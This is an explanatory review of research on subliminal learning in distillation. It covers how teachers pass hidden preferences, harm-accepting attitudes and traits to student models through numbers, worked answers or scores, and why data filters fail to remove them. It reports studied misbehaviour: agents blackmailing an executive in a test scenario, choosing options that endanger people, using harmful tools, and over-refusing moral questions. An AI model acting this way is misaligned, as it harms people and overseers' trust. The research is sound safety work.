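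The teacher's vector is the average difference between its activations with the cat prompt and with a neutral one. The student's vector is the average change in its activations from before training to after, measured with a neutral prompt both times. As training went on, the two vectors became closely aligned. The vectors of control students stayed nearly perpendicular to the teacher's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).

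The researchers also intervened on the vector to test whether it causes the preference, since alignment alone doesn't show this. Adding the student's vector to a model that hadn't been trained on the numbers made that model favour cats. Resetting the trained student's activations along this direction to their original values removed over half of its cat answers. The researchers made similar changes to the teacher while it wrote the numbers. Removing the vector from a teacher with the cat prompt produced numbers that taught students almost nothing about cats, while adding it to the original model without the prompt produced numbers that did transmit the preference.

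The account also predicts which traits transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals on Qwen2.5 and found that the more an animal's vector steered the untrained model, the more the student tended to prefer that animal (a rank correlation of 0.75). Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the untrained model, and none of these preferences transferred. Students also learned random vectors but showed no visible preference as a result, so a student can copy its teacher's internal change without showing the trait.

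In Qwen2.5, adding the vector does not fully reproduce the student's preference for cats, and removing it does not fully eliminate that preference. The main experiments also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The rank of the correction limits how many independent directions it can use. When Blank and colleagues instead trained all the weights of three models, the students showed no more of the preference than the untrained models did. Some steering vectors still transferred under full fine-tuning, but more weakly.

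### Rank and system prompt

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the LoRA rank and found that transfer usually rose and then fell as rank increased. Before training, the Qwen2.5 student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on data from a teacher that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32, and 22.0% at rank 256. If the teacher always mentioned wolves, the transfer ratio is −0.09 at rank 2 and 0.46 at rank 32. The best rank differed between animals and was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. Full fine-tuning removed the effect.

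The system prompt matters even more. Nief and colleagues trained a rank-8 student on the wolf teacher's numbers with the prompt "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI. You are a helpful assistant." The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 0.9% when tested with Qwen's default prompt, which names Qwen and Alibaba Cloud instead. A developer who tests a student with a different system prompt from the training prompt could easily miss what it has learned.

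To find out why, they switched the LoRA correction on and off at individual tokens. For students trained with Qwen's default prompt, applying it only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect, while applying it everywhere else produced very little of it. The preference appears to have become tied to a word that was present throughout training.

Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia-160M under full fine-tuning. They also found it with plain gradient descent, which had failed for Blank and colleagues, but this needed a much higher learning rate (the size of each training step) than Adam, the usual optimiser. It is therefore too strong to call the effect a LoRA artifact in general, though that description fits the larger chat models fairly well under the settings researchers have tried.

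### Emerald teachers and green students

A test that asks only about the teacher's favourite can miss a good deal of what the student learned. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 colours, animals or cities as a favourite and measured how the student's preference for all 30 changed. For a teacher with trait z and a possible answer z′, the entry in their 30-by-30 matrix is

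SL(z, z′) = E[ log( p_after(z′ | q) / p_before(z′ | q) ) ],

where q is one of ten questions such as "What's your favorite color?" and E is the average over them. If the probability of "green" doubles on every question, the entry is log 2, or about 0.69.

Training a student model on numbers from a teacher that loved emerald could increase its preference for green more than its preference for emerald. Zhao and Zhong tested 30 combinations of model, trait category, data type and training method, with 30 teachers in each. In 678 of the 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 508 a trait from the same group did, such as a colour of similar hue. The teacher's trait still came first in about a quarter of cases, compared with about one in 30 expected from a random ranking of 30 answers.

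Because the entries are ratios, they favour answers that were rare at the start. An answer that rises from 0.1% to 1% has a ratio of 10, while one that rises from 20% to 60% has a ratio of only 3. Zhao and Zhong report that the findings persist when they rank answers by final probability instead. The two-weight example above can also produce a student that favours green after imitating an emerald teacher. If the numbers depend twice as strongly on a weight for green as on a weight for emerald, a student that imitates the teacher's numbers perfectly ends with 0.4 of green and 0.2 of emerald.

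The matrix compares each student only with its own starting point. A teacher told to love emerald may also like green more than before, in which case the student's shift towards green is partly imitation rather than off-target. The steering account fits the results in either case. When Zhao and Zhong added each teacher's vector to the untrained model, the changes across all 30 answers correlated with those in the trained students, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 in twelve settings on Qwen2.5. Students tended to shift towards whole groups of related traits early in training and towards more specific traits later.

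### Preferences in a judge's scores

A student can also acquire a trait from a teacher without imitating anything the teacher writes. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The student wrote eight lists of invented syllables or numbers for each prompt, the teacher scored them, and training made the lists with above-average scores more likely. The teacher was the student's original model with an added preference for one animal, and it scored each list by the log-probability it gave that list.

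Any such training changes a student, whatever the judge prefers, so Kim and Choi ran each experiment twice from the same starting weights, with judges that had different preferences, and compared the two students. For example, one judge preferred elephants and the other tigers. They tested 48 combinations of student, animal pair, list type and method of giving the judge its preference, two of which failed a validity check. In 17 of the remaining 46, the students differed in the direction of their judges' preferences, with an expected false-discovery rate of 5%.

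These effects are small. A typical score of 0.035 means the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differs by about 7% between the students. In four of the combinations with established transfer, the animals students chose hardly changed. But the judges' scores did cause the transfer, since it disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed.

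The number lists carried the preference through the size of their numbers, because each animal prompt made the judge favour larger or smaller ones. A judge prompted with "You hate" an animal mostly had the same size bias as one prompted with "You love" it. Kim and Choi retested six combinations, and transfer occurred in five with love, three with hate and two with a neutral mention. The student may therefore learn an association with the animal's name more than the judge's attitude to the animal.

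### Whether teacher and student must share a base model

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student. Cloud and colleagues had also found that number lists do not reliably transmit preferences between different base models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, which Cloud and colleagues think is because both were probably trained from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights.

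Blank and colleagues varied both the model family and the model size. They swapped number lists between Qwen2.5 and OLMo-3 in both directions, for three animals, and found no clear transfer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, when teacher and student both had 7 billion parameters, the student's preference for cats rose from 2.0% to 67.7%. In students of four other sizes trained on the same teacher's numbers, it changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

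Two chat models can differ in initial weights, training text, size and architecture at once, so these comparisons cannot show which difference matters. Tang and colleagues varied these properties more selectively, using base models whose developers had changed the initial weights, the order of the pretraining data or the text itself. They trained students on a teacher's number lists under many settings and compared each student's probability of naming the teacher's preferred animal with those of control students. The table shows the number of runs in which the student scored above every control and the median gain among only those runs.

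| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
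| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more such runs than chance would produce, so transfer does not require a shared base model, although sharing one makes a large difference. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, which ordinary developers would try to avoid. The earlier null results are compatible with transfer between different base models, since an effect of one or two points in a minority of runs is easy to miss.

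The advantage of a shared model mostly disappeared when Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation on ordinary text. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. But this signal is less hidden than a list of numbers, because the teacher gives "bear" a higher probability as the next word even when no animal appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues restricted training to the teacher's ten likeliest tokens and removed animal names from the loss, transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but did not disappear. There was almost no transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M after a similar removal.

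The strength of a teacher's preference does not determine how much of it a student acquires. Tang and colleagues gave their on-policy teachers the preference for bears by training them on synthetic documents that mentioned the animal's popularity in passing. Moving those mentions from the end of each document to the start left the teacher's preference about as strong, but its students acquired much less of it. Writing the mentions in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened its students' preference.

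## Reasoning answers from teachers with opposite attitudes to harm

When teacher and student come from different base models, number lists seldom transfer a preference, and the effect is usually small. Worked answers to science questions can have a larger effect. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen made one copy of a model more willing to put people at risk and another copy less willing. Both copies answered the same science questions correctly, but students trained on those answers acquired much of the difference in the teachers' willingness to put people at risk, even though the students came from other base models.

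To measure attitudes to harm, Tang and Yen used scenarios from *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025). In each one, a model managing an operation must choose between an option that achieves its objective but puts people at risk and a safe option that falls short of the objective. For example, an AI that runs a delivery fleet can halve delivery times by using routes that carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The scenarios also push the model towards the harmful option, for instance by mentioning that competitors already do the same. Harm avoidance is the percentage of scenarios in which the model chooses the safe option.

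In a parallel set of scenarios, only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture are at risk. The sensible choice is to accept the damage, and Simhi and colleagues call the percentage of times a model does so control pragmatism. This measure helps separate concern for people from a general reluctance to damage anything.

### Two teachers from one model

The teachers began as copies of Qwen3-32B. Tang and Yen prepared 22 unfinished first-person sentences, each with two possible endings. For example, "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I" can end with "hold the change until the injury risk is removed" or with "treat two percent as low enough to proceed". They trained one teacher to prefer the careful endings and the other to prefer the harmful ones. At each training step, a search procedure found a small change to the teacher's internal activations that pushed it away from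 its intended ending. Training then adjusted the weights so that the teacher gave the intended ending despite the push.

A control copy got the same training on sentences unrelated to harm, such as whether to give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Tang and Yen needed this control because, in a pilot that trained models to agree or disagree with statements, neutral statements alone had reproduced 59% of the shift towards harmful choices. With the new sentences, the control copy avoided harm in 48.6% of scenarios, not significantly different from the original model's 50.6%.

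Most of the gap between the altered teachers (24.9% and 56.3%) comes from the harm-accepting one, which moved 26 points from the original model, while the other moved 6. Neither differed significantly from the original in knowledge, instruction following or refusal of harmful requests.

Each version of the model then answered 16,364 science and technology questions, some multiple-choice and some open-ended. Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 questions that all four versions (the original, the two altered teachers and the control) answered correctly at least once. For each question, they took the first correct answer from the original model and from each altered teacher, which gave them three training sets with the same questions. A difference between students therefore can't come from one teacher knowing more or answering different questions. None of the text contains harmful requests or refusals.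 The answers still differ in wording, and the harm-avoiding teacher's answers contain about 5% more tokens in total.

The students were Qwen2.5-7B, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and Mistral's Ministral-8B. Tang and Yen trained a separate copy of each on every training set, using SFT with LoRA. LoRA may have enlarged the effect, since Nief and colleagues found stronger subliminal learning with it than with full fine-tuning, as did Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*.

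### Teacher and student levels

The table gives harm avoidance in percent for both families of teachers that Tang and Yen used. They made the second family by altering Mistral-Small-3.2-24B in the same way as the first.

| Model | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B teachers themselves | – | 24.9 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
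| Qwen2.5-7B student | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite student | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |
| Ministral student | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.0 | 34.2 |
| Mistral-Small teachers themselves | – | 21.2 | 36.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 35.3 | 30.8 | 26.6 | 44.3 |
| Granite student | 24.1 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 30.7 |
| Ministral student | 14.0 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 |

The two altered Qwen3-32B teachers are 31.4 points apart. Their students are 27.7 points apart for Qwen2.5-7B (88% of the teachers' gap), 23.5 for Granite (75%) and 15.2 for Ministral (48%). Comparing two students of the same base model cancels out their shared starting level and any effect common to both training sets, such as practice in step-by-step reasoning.

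The starting level matters when looking at individual students. Ministral initially avoided harm in only 14.0% of scenarios. Even the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm more often than that, and training on its answers made Ministral more careful too (a transfer ratio of 0.45). Granite started at 24.1%, less than a point below the same teacher, and rose to 28.1%. Its transfer ratio is 4.9, which means very little because its starting rate was so close to the teacher's rate.

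The Qwen2.5-7B student scored 58.7%, 2.4 points higher than its harm-avoiding teacher, with a transfer ratio of 1.12. The test settings appear to match, since Tang and Yen describe one procedure in which every model sees the same scenarios, reasons step by step before choosing, and always outputs the most likely next token. They did not test whether the student differs from its teacher. The reported percentages correspond to 2,096 answers per model, two for each of 1,048 scenarios. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points, so chance could easily explain the student's higher score.

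Tang and Yen also retrained some of the students with two more random seeds. Over three seeds, the Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-avoiding teacher averaged 55.5%, slightly below the teacher, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Its average transfer ratio was 0.96, so it matched the teacher about as closely as the experiment can show. The student of the harm-accepting teacher had an average ratio of only 0.29. Averaging over the seeds also shrank the gaps between students, to 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 19.6 for Granite, but the student of the harm-avoiding teacher was significantly more careful than its counterpart in every seed.

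The evidence of overshoot is better on control pragmatism. The Granite student of the harm-avoiding teacher fell from 94.7% to 81.7%, below the teacher's 87.0%, and its average over three seeds was almost the same. Its drop was 1.7 times the gap between its starting score and the teacher's score. The student ended up more reluctant than its teacher to damage furniture, although it protected people less often. The teacher's altered attitude probably isn't the reason, since the Granite student of the original Qwen3-32B was also less pragmatic than its teacher, at 86.2% against 92.3%.

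None of these harm-avoidance rates carries over to other setups. Simhi and colleagues measured 20.5% for Qwen3-32B, while Tang and Yen measured 50.6% for the same model. The prompt alone can make a large difference. Before any distillation, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 34.9% of scenarios when asked to reason first and 16.8% when asked for a direct answer. Granite's rate was lower when asked to reason first (24.1%) than when asked for a direct answer (33.3%).

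### Mistral teachers and refusal tests

Transfer from the Mistral teachers was weaker. The altered teachers are 26.8 points apart, but their students are only 13.6 points apart for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.0 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. All three Granite students ended near 31%, so training on Mistral answers changed Granite by about the same amount whatever the teacher's attitude. When trained on the original Mistral model's answers, Qwen2.5-7B moved away from its teacher, falling from 35.3% to 26.6% although the teacher was at 36.8%. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause of the weaker transfer. Ministral shares a developer with the Mistral teachers, but that didn't strengthen the transfer.

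They also tested how often students complied with harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and found no consistent difference between students of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers. Faithful imitation would give the same result, because the altered Qwen teachers themselves complied with nearly equal shares of HarmBench requests, 5.5% and 5.0%. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a similar split in student agents, whose default actions became more destructive when instructions were ambiguous, although they still largely obeyed explicit prohibitions.

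Results from PropensityBench, which offers an agent a harmful tool when the legitimate one keeps failing, are harder to interpret. When the harmful tool's name made the harm obvious, the Granite student of the harm-accepting Qwen teacher used it in 74.7% of the scenarios where it called any tool, compared with 68.1% for the Granite student of the teacher with the opposite attitude. For the Qwen2.5-7B students, the figures were 30.6% and 25.5%. But the Qwen2.5-7B students called a tool in only 37% and 17% of all scenarios, compared with 99% before distillation, and the Granite result depends on how the test scores unfinished scenarios.

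### Divergence tokens

Cloud and colleagues' theorem assumes a shared starting point, so it doesn't cover these students, whose initial weights differ from their teachers'. Tang and Yen therefore looked for the signal in the text. At every position of an answer, they gave both altered Qwen teachers the text so far and recorded which next token each ranked first. A divergence token is one that the teacher that wrote the answer ranked first and the other teacher did not. About 2% of positions had a divergence token.

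The most frequent divergence tokens were articles, punctuation and mathematical symbols, but some less common words differed more between the teachers. "How" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in none of its appearances in the harm-avoiding teacher's. "Hold" was a divergence token in 39% of its appearances in the harm-avoiding teacher's answers and in none of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's.

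Neither list of frequent tokens contains a word about harm or safety. However, several of the words with the largest differences also occur in the endings the teachers had learned, such as "round the risk down" for the harm-accepting teacher and "hold the change" for the harm-avoiding one. Some divergence tokens may therefore be traces of the 22 training sentences. A teacher that became cautious through ordinary post-training might leave different or fewer traces in its answers.

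Tang and Yen then trained new students with the divergence tokens excluded from the loss, and others with an equal number of randomly chosen positions excluded. The gap between the two Granite students was 26.1 points when random positions were excluded and 9.5 when divergence tokens were, a reduction of 64%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap fell from 27.1 points to 19.6, a reduction of 28%. Accuracy on unseen science questions did not change significantly.

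The result for Granite is more convincing. Its gap after exclusion was 9.5 points, well below the 16.7 to 23.5 points seen across the three seeds without exclusion. Qwen2.5-7B's gap after exclusion was 19.6 points, which is within its range of 18.7 to 27.7 without exclusion. Schrodi and colleagues had earlier used the same intervention on number lists, where it largely suppressed transfer. In worked answers, a significant gap remained for both students, so other positions must carry part of the signal.

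Tang and Yen gradually moved the weights of the harm-avoiding teacher's student towards those of the harm-accepting teacher's student. The rate of harmful choices rose along the way, while a random change of the same size had no comparable effect. This resembles the steering vectors that Blank and colleagues found in students trained on number lists. However, an equally large move towards the student of the original Qwen3-32B produced a third to a half of the rise, so the direction is not unique to harm acceptance.

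### Rewriting the answers

If the exact wording carries the attitude, a paraphrase by another model should weaken it. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained students rewrite the Qwen teachers' answers, then trained all three students on each version. They adapted their instructions from *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), which found that paraphrases could raise a student's preference for an animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of that animal. The teacher with the preference wrote those paraphrases and could add its own wording, whereas Tang and Yen's rewriters had no altered attitude to add.

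In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often than the student of the opposite teacher. The rewriter also affected the results. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers as rewritten by Granite, its harm avoidance rose by 11.4 points. When it trained on Ministral's version of the same teacher's answers, its harm avoidance fell by 10.1 points. The fall is consistent with Ministral being the least careful of the three models. But Granite was also less careful than Qwen2.5-7B at the start, so a shift towards the rewriter's level can't explain the rise.

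The paraphrases may have been too close to the originals to be a hard test. In the answers that Qwen2.5-7B rewrote, more than 90% of the words from divergence positions still appeared somewhere, and 63% to 66% of them were divergence tokens again, compared with 6% to 12% for words from randomly chosen positions.

### Teacher scores without teacher text

On-policy distillation uses no text from the teacher. Tang and Yen used it to train Qwen2.5-7B and Granite on the 6,943 questions, with the Qwen teachers and reverse KL divergence. Averaged over three seeds, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios after training with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% after training with the harm-avoiding one. Granite avoided harm in 33.4% and 42.5%, respectively.

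These gaps are less than half the average gaps after training on teacher-written answers. The harm-avoiding teacher hardly affected Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 34.9%, so the transfer ratio is about 0.04, compared with 0.65 for the harm-accepting teacher. Tang and Yen used one untuned setting and 217 training steps, and a longer run might have given a different result. Granite also became slightly less accurate on unseen science questions, so the attitude transferred without the skill that distillation is supposed to provide.

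### Later safety training

Tang and Yen next tried to remove the harm-accepting teacher's influence. They further trained students of that teacher and of the original Qwen3-32B on 5,000 examples from a public safety dataset. One method was direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference tuning.

Safety training with DPO made every student more careful, but the students of the two teachers still differed. The Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-accepting teacher rose from 31.0% to 39.3% and the student of the original teacher from 45.6% to 52.1%, so the gap fell only from 14.6 points to 12.8. For Granite, the gap fell from 16.6 points to 7.0. DPO raised the Granite student of the original teacher to 72.5%, past the 50.6% of its teacher, Qwen3-32B.

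SFT on safety responses for the same prompts had the opposite effect. Harm avoidance dropped to 3–8% in all four students, and compliance with HarmBench requests rose to about 60%. Accuracy on unseen science questions also fell by more than 13 points.

Mixing the training data beforehand worked better for Qwen2.5-7B. When answers from the original teacher replaced half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers, harm avoidance was 47.4%, about the level of a student trained only on the original teacher. Granite needed 75% replacement to reach that level.

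### Students of unaltered teachers

Developers don't normally make their teachers harm-accepting on purpose, so students of unaltered teachers are closer to ordinary practice. In Tang and Yen's data, one such teacher, the original Qwen3-32B, complied with 4.5% of HarmBench requests. Its student Qwen2.5-7B complied with 12.5% before distillation and 21.0% afterwards, so it moved away from the teacher, with a transfer ratio of about −1.1. Granite, another student, moved slightly towards the teacher, from 10.5% to 9.0%.

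*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) also reports worse safety after distillation from an unaltered teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, and suggests that students magnify a teacher's small flaws. A simpler explanation for Qwen2.5-7B is that its training set contained no refusals, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's tendency to refuse even without a flawed teacher.

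Broader evaluations usually do not include the teacher. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) examined models that had learned step-by-step reasoning by distillation from a stronger teacher. It compared them with instruction-tuned baselines, which were trained to follow instructions but not to reason this way.

The distilled models did worse than the baselines on some measures and better on others. Under neutral instructions, the rate of stereotyped responses rose from 4.9% to 10.5%, while toxicity rose only from 17.7% to 20.3%. The distilled models protected privacy better. When the prompt contained three examples that encouraged disclosing personal data, the baselines leaked such data in 96.5% of cases and the distilled models in 49.7%. With three examples of refusal instead, the rates were 22.4% and 5.1%. The distilled models also refused to answer 32.0%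 of short moral questions under neutral instructions, compared with 0.5% for the baselines.

Kini and colleagues treat SFT on written-out reasoning as separate from distillation, although it is also distillation whenever another model wrote the reasoning. Toxicity rose only slightly after what they call distillation but reached 41.9% after SFT on written-out reasoning, so not every way of imitating a reasoning teacher keeps the rise small.

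These figures can't show whether a student diverged from its teacher. A student whose rate of stereotyped responses rose from 4.9% to 10.5% would have undershot a teacher with a rate of 20% (a transfer ratio of 0.37) but overshot one with a rate of 7% (a ratio of 2.7). The starting level is also uncertain unless the developer trained the student from the same model used as its baseline.

Kini and colleagues suggest that a broad shift in what the models write, measured by KL divergence from the baseline, causes the regressions, but their results support this only loosely. On toxicity prompts with neutral instructions, the divergence was similar for a distilled model (357) and one trained with reinforcement learning (346), yet average toxicity rose by less than 3 points after distillation and by nearly 14 after reinforcement learning. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*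 (2026) recommends testing the specific behaviour that a student's intended use requires, for example with prompts near the boundary of what is safe.

Shubham and colleagues tried to repair distilled students without access to the original distillation data. To protect the student's other abilities, their method changes the weights less in directions that would strongly alter the student's predictions on a substitute set of texts. Besides the gains on ethics, the repair improved a truthfulness measure by 1.6% to 4.8% in the GPT-2 students and by 4.0% to 6.1% in students from an early Qwen family. Shubham and colleagues compare each student before and after the repair but give no scores for the teachers, so the repair may have made the students more or less like their teachers.

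## Gemini 3 Flash trained on other models' answers

In June 2026, the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind published tests comparing student models with the unaltered teacher models whose answers they were trained on. The team trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, several times on the same 10,000 prompts, using answers from a different source each time. Teachers that blackmailed more in a contrived scenario, or doubted the current date more, tended to have students that did the same. But the students blackmailed more often than their teachers and doubted the date less often. How much negative emotion the students showed barely depended on the teacher.

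The team wanted to explain why a model's unwanted habit often survives after a developer searches the SFT data for rollouts that show it, deletes them and trains again.

The team's earlier post for Google DeepMind, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, gave it reason to focus on SFT. The team compared versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only SFT after pretraining with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two versions scored similarly on unsafe answers, needless refusals, cheating at a programming task and several other measures. The team limits this claim to Gemini. One reader objected that the result may only show that Google's reinforcement learning does little for safety. Another asked how much pretraining contributes, which the comparison doesn't measure.

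### One set of prompts, four sets of answers

The blackmail test modifies an Anthropic scenario in which an AI agent reading a company's email discovers an executive's affair and could use it as leverage. The score is the percentage of rollouts in which the model uses blackmail. To test date doubt, the team gave models 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026, and counted how often a model questioned, in its reasoning or its answer, whether it was really 2026. In the negative emotion test, a simulated user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and the score is the average intensity of the negative emotion the model expresses, from 0 to 10. A language model judged all three tests.

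The team drew the 10,000 prompts at random from OLMo 3's public SFT data. The first set of answers came with that data and was written by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another set, with one answer per prompt.

OLMo 3 was a useful contrast because it lacks the three traits after its own SFT, while Gemini 3 Flash has them after Google's. The two models differ in pretraining, prompts and answers, and any of these could explain the difference in traits. Training the pretrained Gemini model on the OLMo prompts and varying only the answers isolates the teacher's effect.

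### Students above and below their teachers

Gemini 3 Flash kept both the blackmail and the doubt about the date when it trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to the OLMo prompts, but not when it trained on the original OLMo answers. Models trained on Kimi's and GLM's answers also moved toward their teachers' behavior, so the result doesn't depend on some peculiarity of the OLMo answers.

These tests don't give meaningful results for the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash, so it can't provide the starting level for a transfer ratio. The closest substitute is Gemini 3 Flash trained on OLMo's answers. When a teacher shows more of a trait than this substitute, the student trained on that teacher's answers exceeds the teacher's level on blackmail and falls short of it on date doubt.

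The team takes these opposite gaps as evidence that students don't simply absorb whatever traits their teachers have. It suggests that only some of a teacher's traits may transfer on these prompts. A student might pick up a teacher's willingness to play along with a fictional scenario without the restraint that the teacher learned from other training data, which would raise blackmail above the teacher's level. Date doubt could fall below the teacher's level because few of the 10,000 prompts concern dates. Both explanations are guesses that the experiment doesn't test.

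Competence is a complication in the blackmail test, because a model has to notice the opportunity before it can use it. If models that don't notice never blackmail, then

blackmail rate = P(notices the opportunity) × P(blackmails, given that it notices).

A model that notices the opportunity to blackmail in 80% of rollouts and takes it in half of those has a blackmail rate of 40%. A weaker model with the same disposition that notices the opportunity in only 10% has a rate of 5%, and looks much better behaved. The team therefore had a judge check whether each model recognised the opportunity in its written reasoning. OLMo 3 almost never did, so its lack of blackmail is weak evidence about its values.

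The same check supports the comparison between versions of Gemini 3 Flash trained on different models' answers. The version trained on OLMo's answers recognised the opportunity for blackmail only slightly less often than the others, and it was the least likely to blackmail when it did recognise the opportunity. Its restraint therefore isn't just a failure to understand the scenario. However, the check depends on what a model writes down, and versions trained on different models' answers may learn to write down more or less of their reasoning.

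By contrast, negative emotion fell when the team replaced Google's SFT prompts with the OLMo prompts, but then changed little from one teacher to another. Google's prompts may elicit frustrated answers that the OLMo prompts don't, or they may not determine how the model reacts to repeated criticism, and the team could not tell which. Pretraining also seems to matter, because OLMo 3 expressed significantly less negative emotion than Gemini 3 Flash when both pretrained models were trained on the OLMo data.

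### Deleting answers and replacing them

To find out which answers passed on the traits, the team trained Gemini 3 Flash on mixtures of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and the original OLMo answers. With random mixtures, doubt about the date rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers. The results for blackmail were noisier, and fewer Gemini answers were enough to produce it.

The team then picked out two groups from the 10,000 prompts. In 540 prompts, the Gemini or OLMo answer involved role-play, and in 734, either answer mentioned a date. The team ran the four experiments below for each group. The table shows the blackmail results for the role-play prompts. Date doubt followed the same pattern with the date prompts.

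| Answers to the 540 role-play prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Does the student blackmail? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original OLMo answers | Yes |
| Deleted | Original OLMo answers | Almost as with OLMo answers throughout |
| Original OLMo answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
| Deleted | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Almost as with Gemini answers throughout |

So deleting the role-play prompts has almost no effect on the trait, but having another model answer them removes it. The team had already seen deletion fail in a similar way with negative emotion in Google's own SFT data.

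A hypothetical model with two weights shows how this can happen. The first weight, g, is a tendency the student shows everywhere. The second, r, is an adjustment that applies only in role-play, so the student's tendency in role-play is g + r. Both weights start at 0. Suppose Gemini's ordinary answers push g to 1 and its role-play answers push g + r to 1. Training on all of them gives g = 1 and r = 0. If the developer deletes the role-play answers, g is still 1 and r stays at 0, so the student's tendency in role-play is still 1. If the developer instead replaces them with OLMo answers that push g + r to 0, the student learns r = −1 and the tendency disappears in role-play. If the ordinary answers come from OLMo and keep g at 0, adding Gemini's role-play answers pushes r to 1 and creates the tendency in role-play.

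The invented model assumes that ordinary answers without role-play can carry the tendency, which is the puzzling part, and doesn't explain it. But it shows why deletion and replacement differ so much. Deletion removes one source of evidence about how to behave in role-play and lets the student extrapolate from everything else, while replacement trains the student on the opposite behaviour.

It also clarifies what the team means by calling these prompt sets both sufficient and necessary for the traits. Gemini's role-play answers are enough to produce blackmail when all other answers come from the OLMo sources. They aren't necessary in the ordinary sense, since the student still blackmails when it has seen no role-play answers. Blackmail does require that the student hasn't seen contrary role-play answers.

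The team thinks that Gemini often blackmails because it tends to role-play, and that a student acquires the two traits together. Results for other groups of prompts suggest that role-play is only one of the ways a student acquires blackmail. The team also tried 210 prompts that either model refused, 2,327 on which either mentioned that it might be in a simulation, and 89 refusals from WildGuardMix, a dataset of safety-related prompts. None of these groups changed date doubt more than expected, but almost all of them changed the blackmail rate. Gemini's answers to the 89 WildGuardMix prompts raised it, although they made up under 1% of the data. Blackmail rates were noisy even in the random mixtures, so there is stronger evidence that blackmail is sensitive to the training data in general than that any small group has a particular effect.

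Replacing an answer changes both its content and its author. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) separates the two. Its student models learned concern for animal welfare or self-preservation either from teacher-written reasoning or from their own rewrites of the same content. The teacher's version produced stronger traits, while the rewrites preserved more accuracy on GPQA, a hard science test. Part of the effect of replacing answers may therefore come from the change of author.

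### Seven explanations for failed filters

The team started with seven possible explanations for why filters fail, and the experiments weaken several of them for blackmail and date doubt.

The student trained on the OLMo answers had the same pretraining and lost both traits, so pretraining had not fixed them too firmly for SFT data to change.

Two explanations concern the SFT prompts. They might leave the tested behaviour unspecified, so that the model falls back on habits from pretraining, or training on them might teach something odd regardless of which model answers them. Neither explanation can account for the difference between students trained on the same prompts with different answers. Both remain possible for negative emotion, which changed with the prompts but not with the teacher.

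Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student share their initial weights. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not, and Kimi and GLM come from other developers, so the team treats the results as evidence against subliminal learning as the explanation. An effect that changed whether a student blackmails would be unusually large for subliminal learning between different base models.

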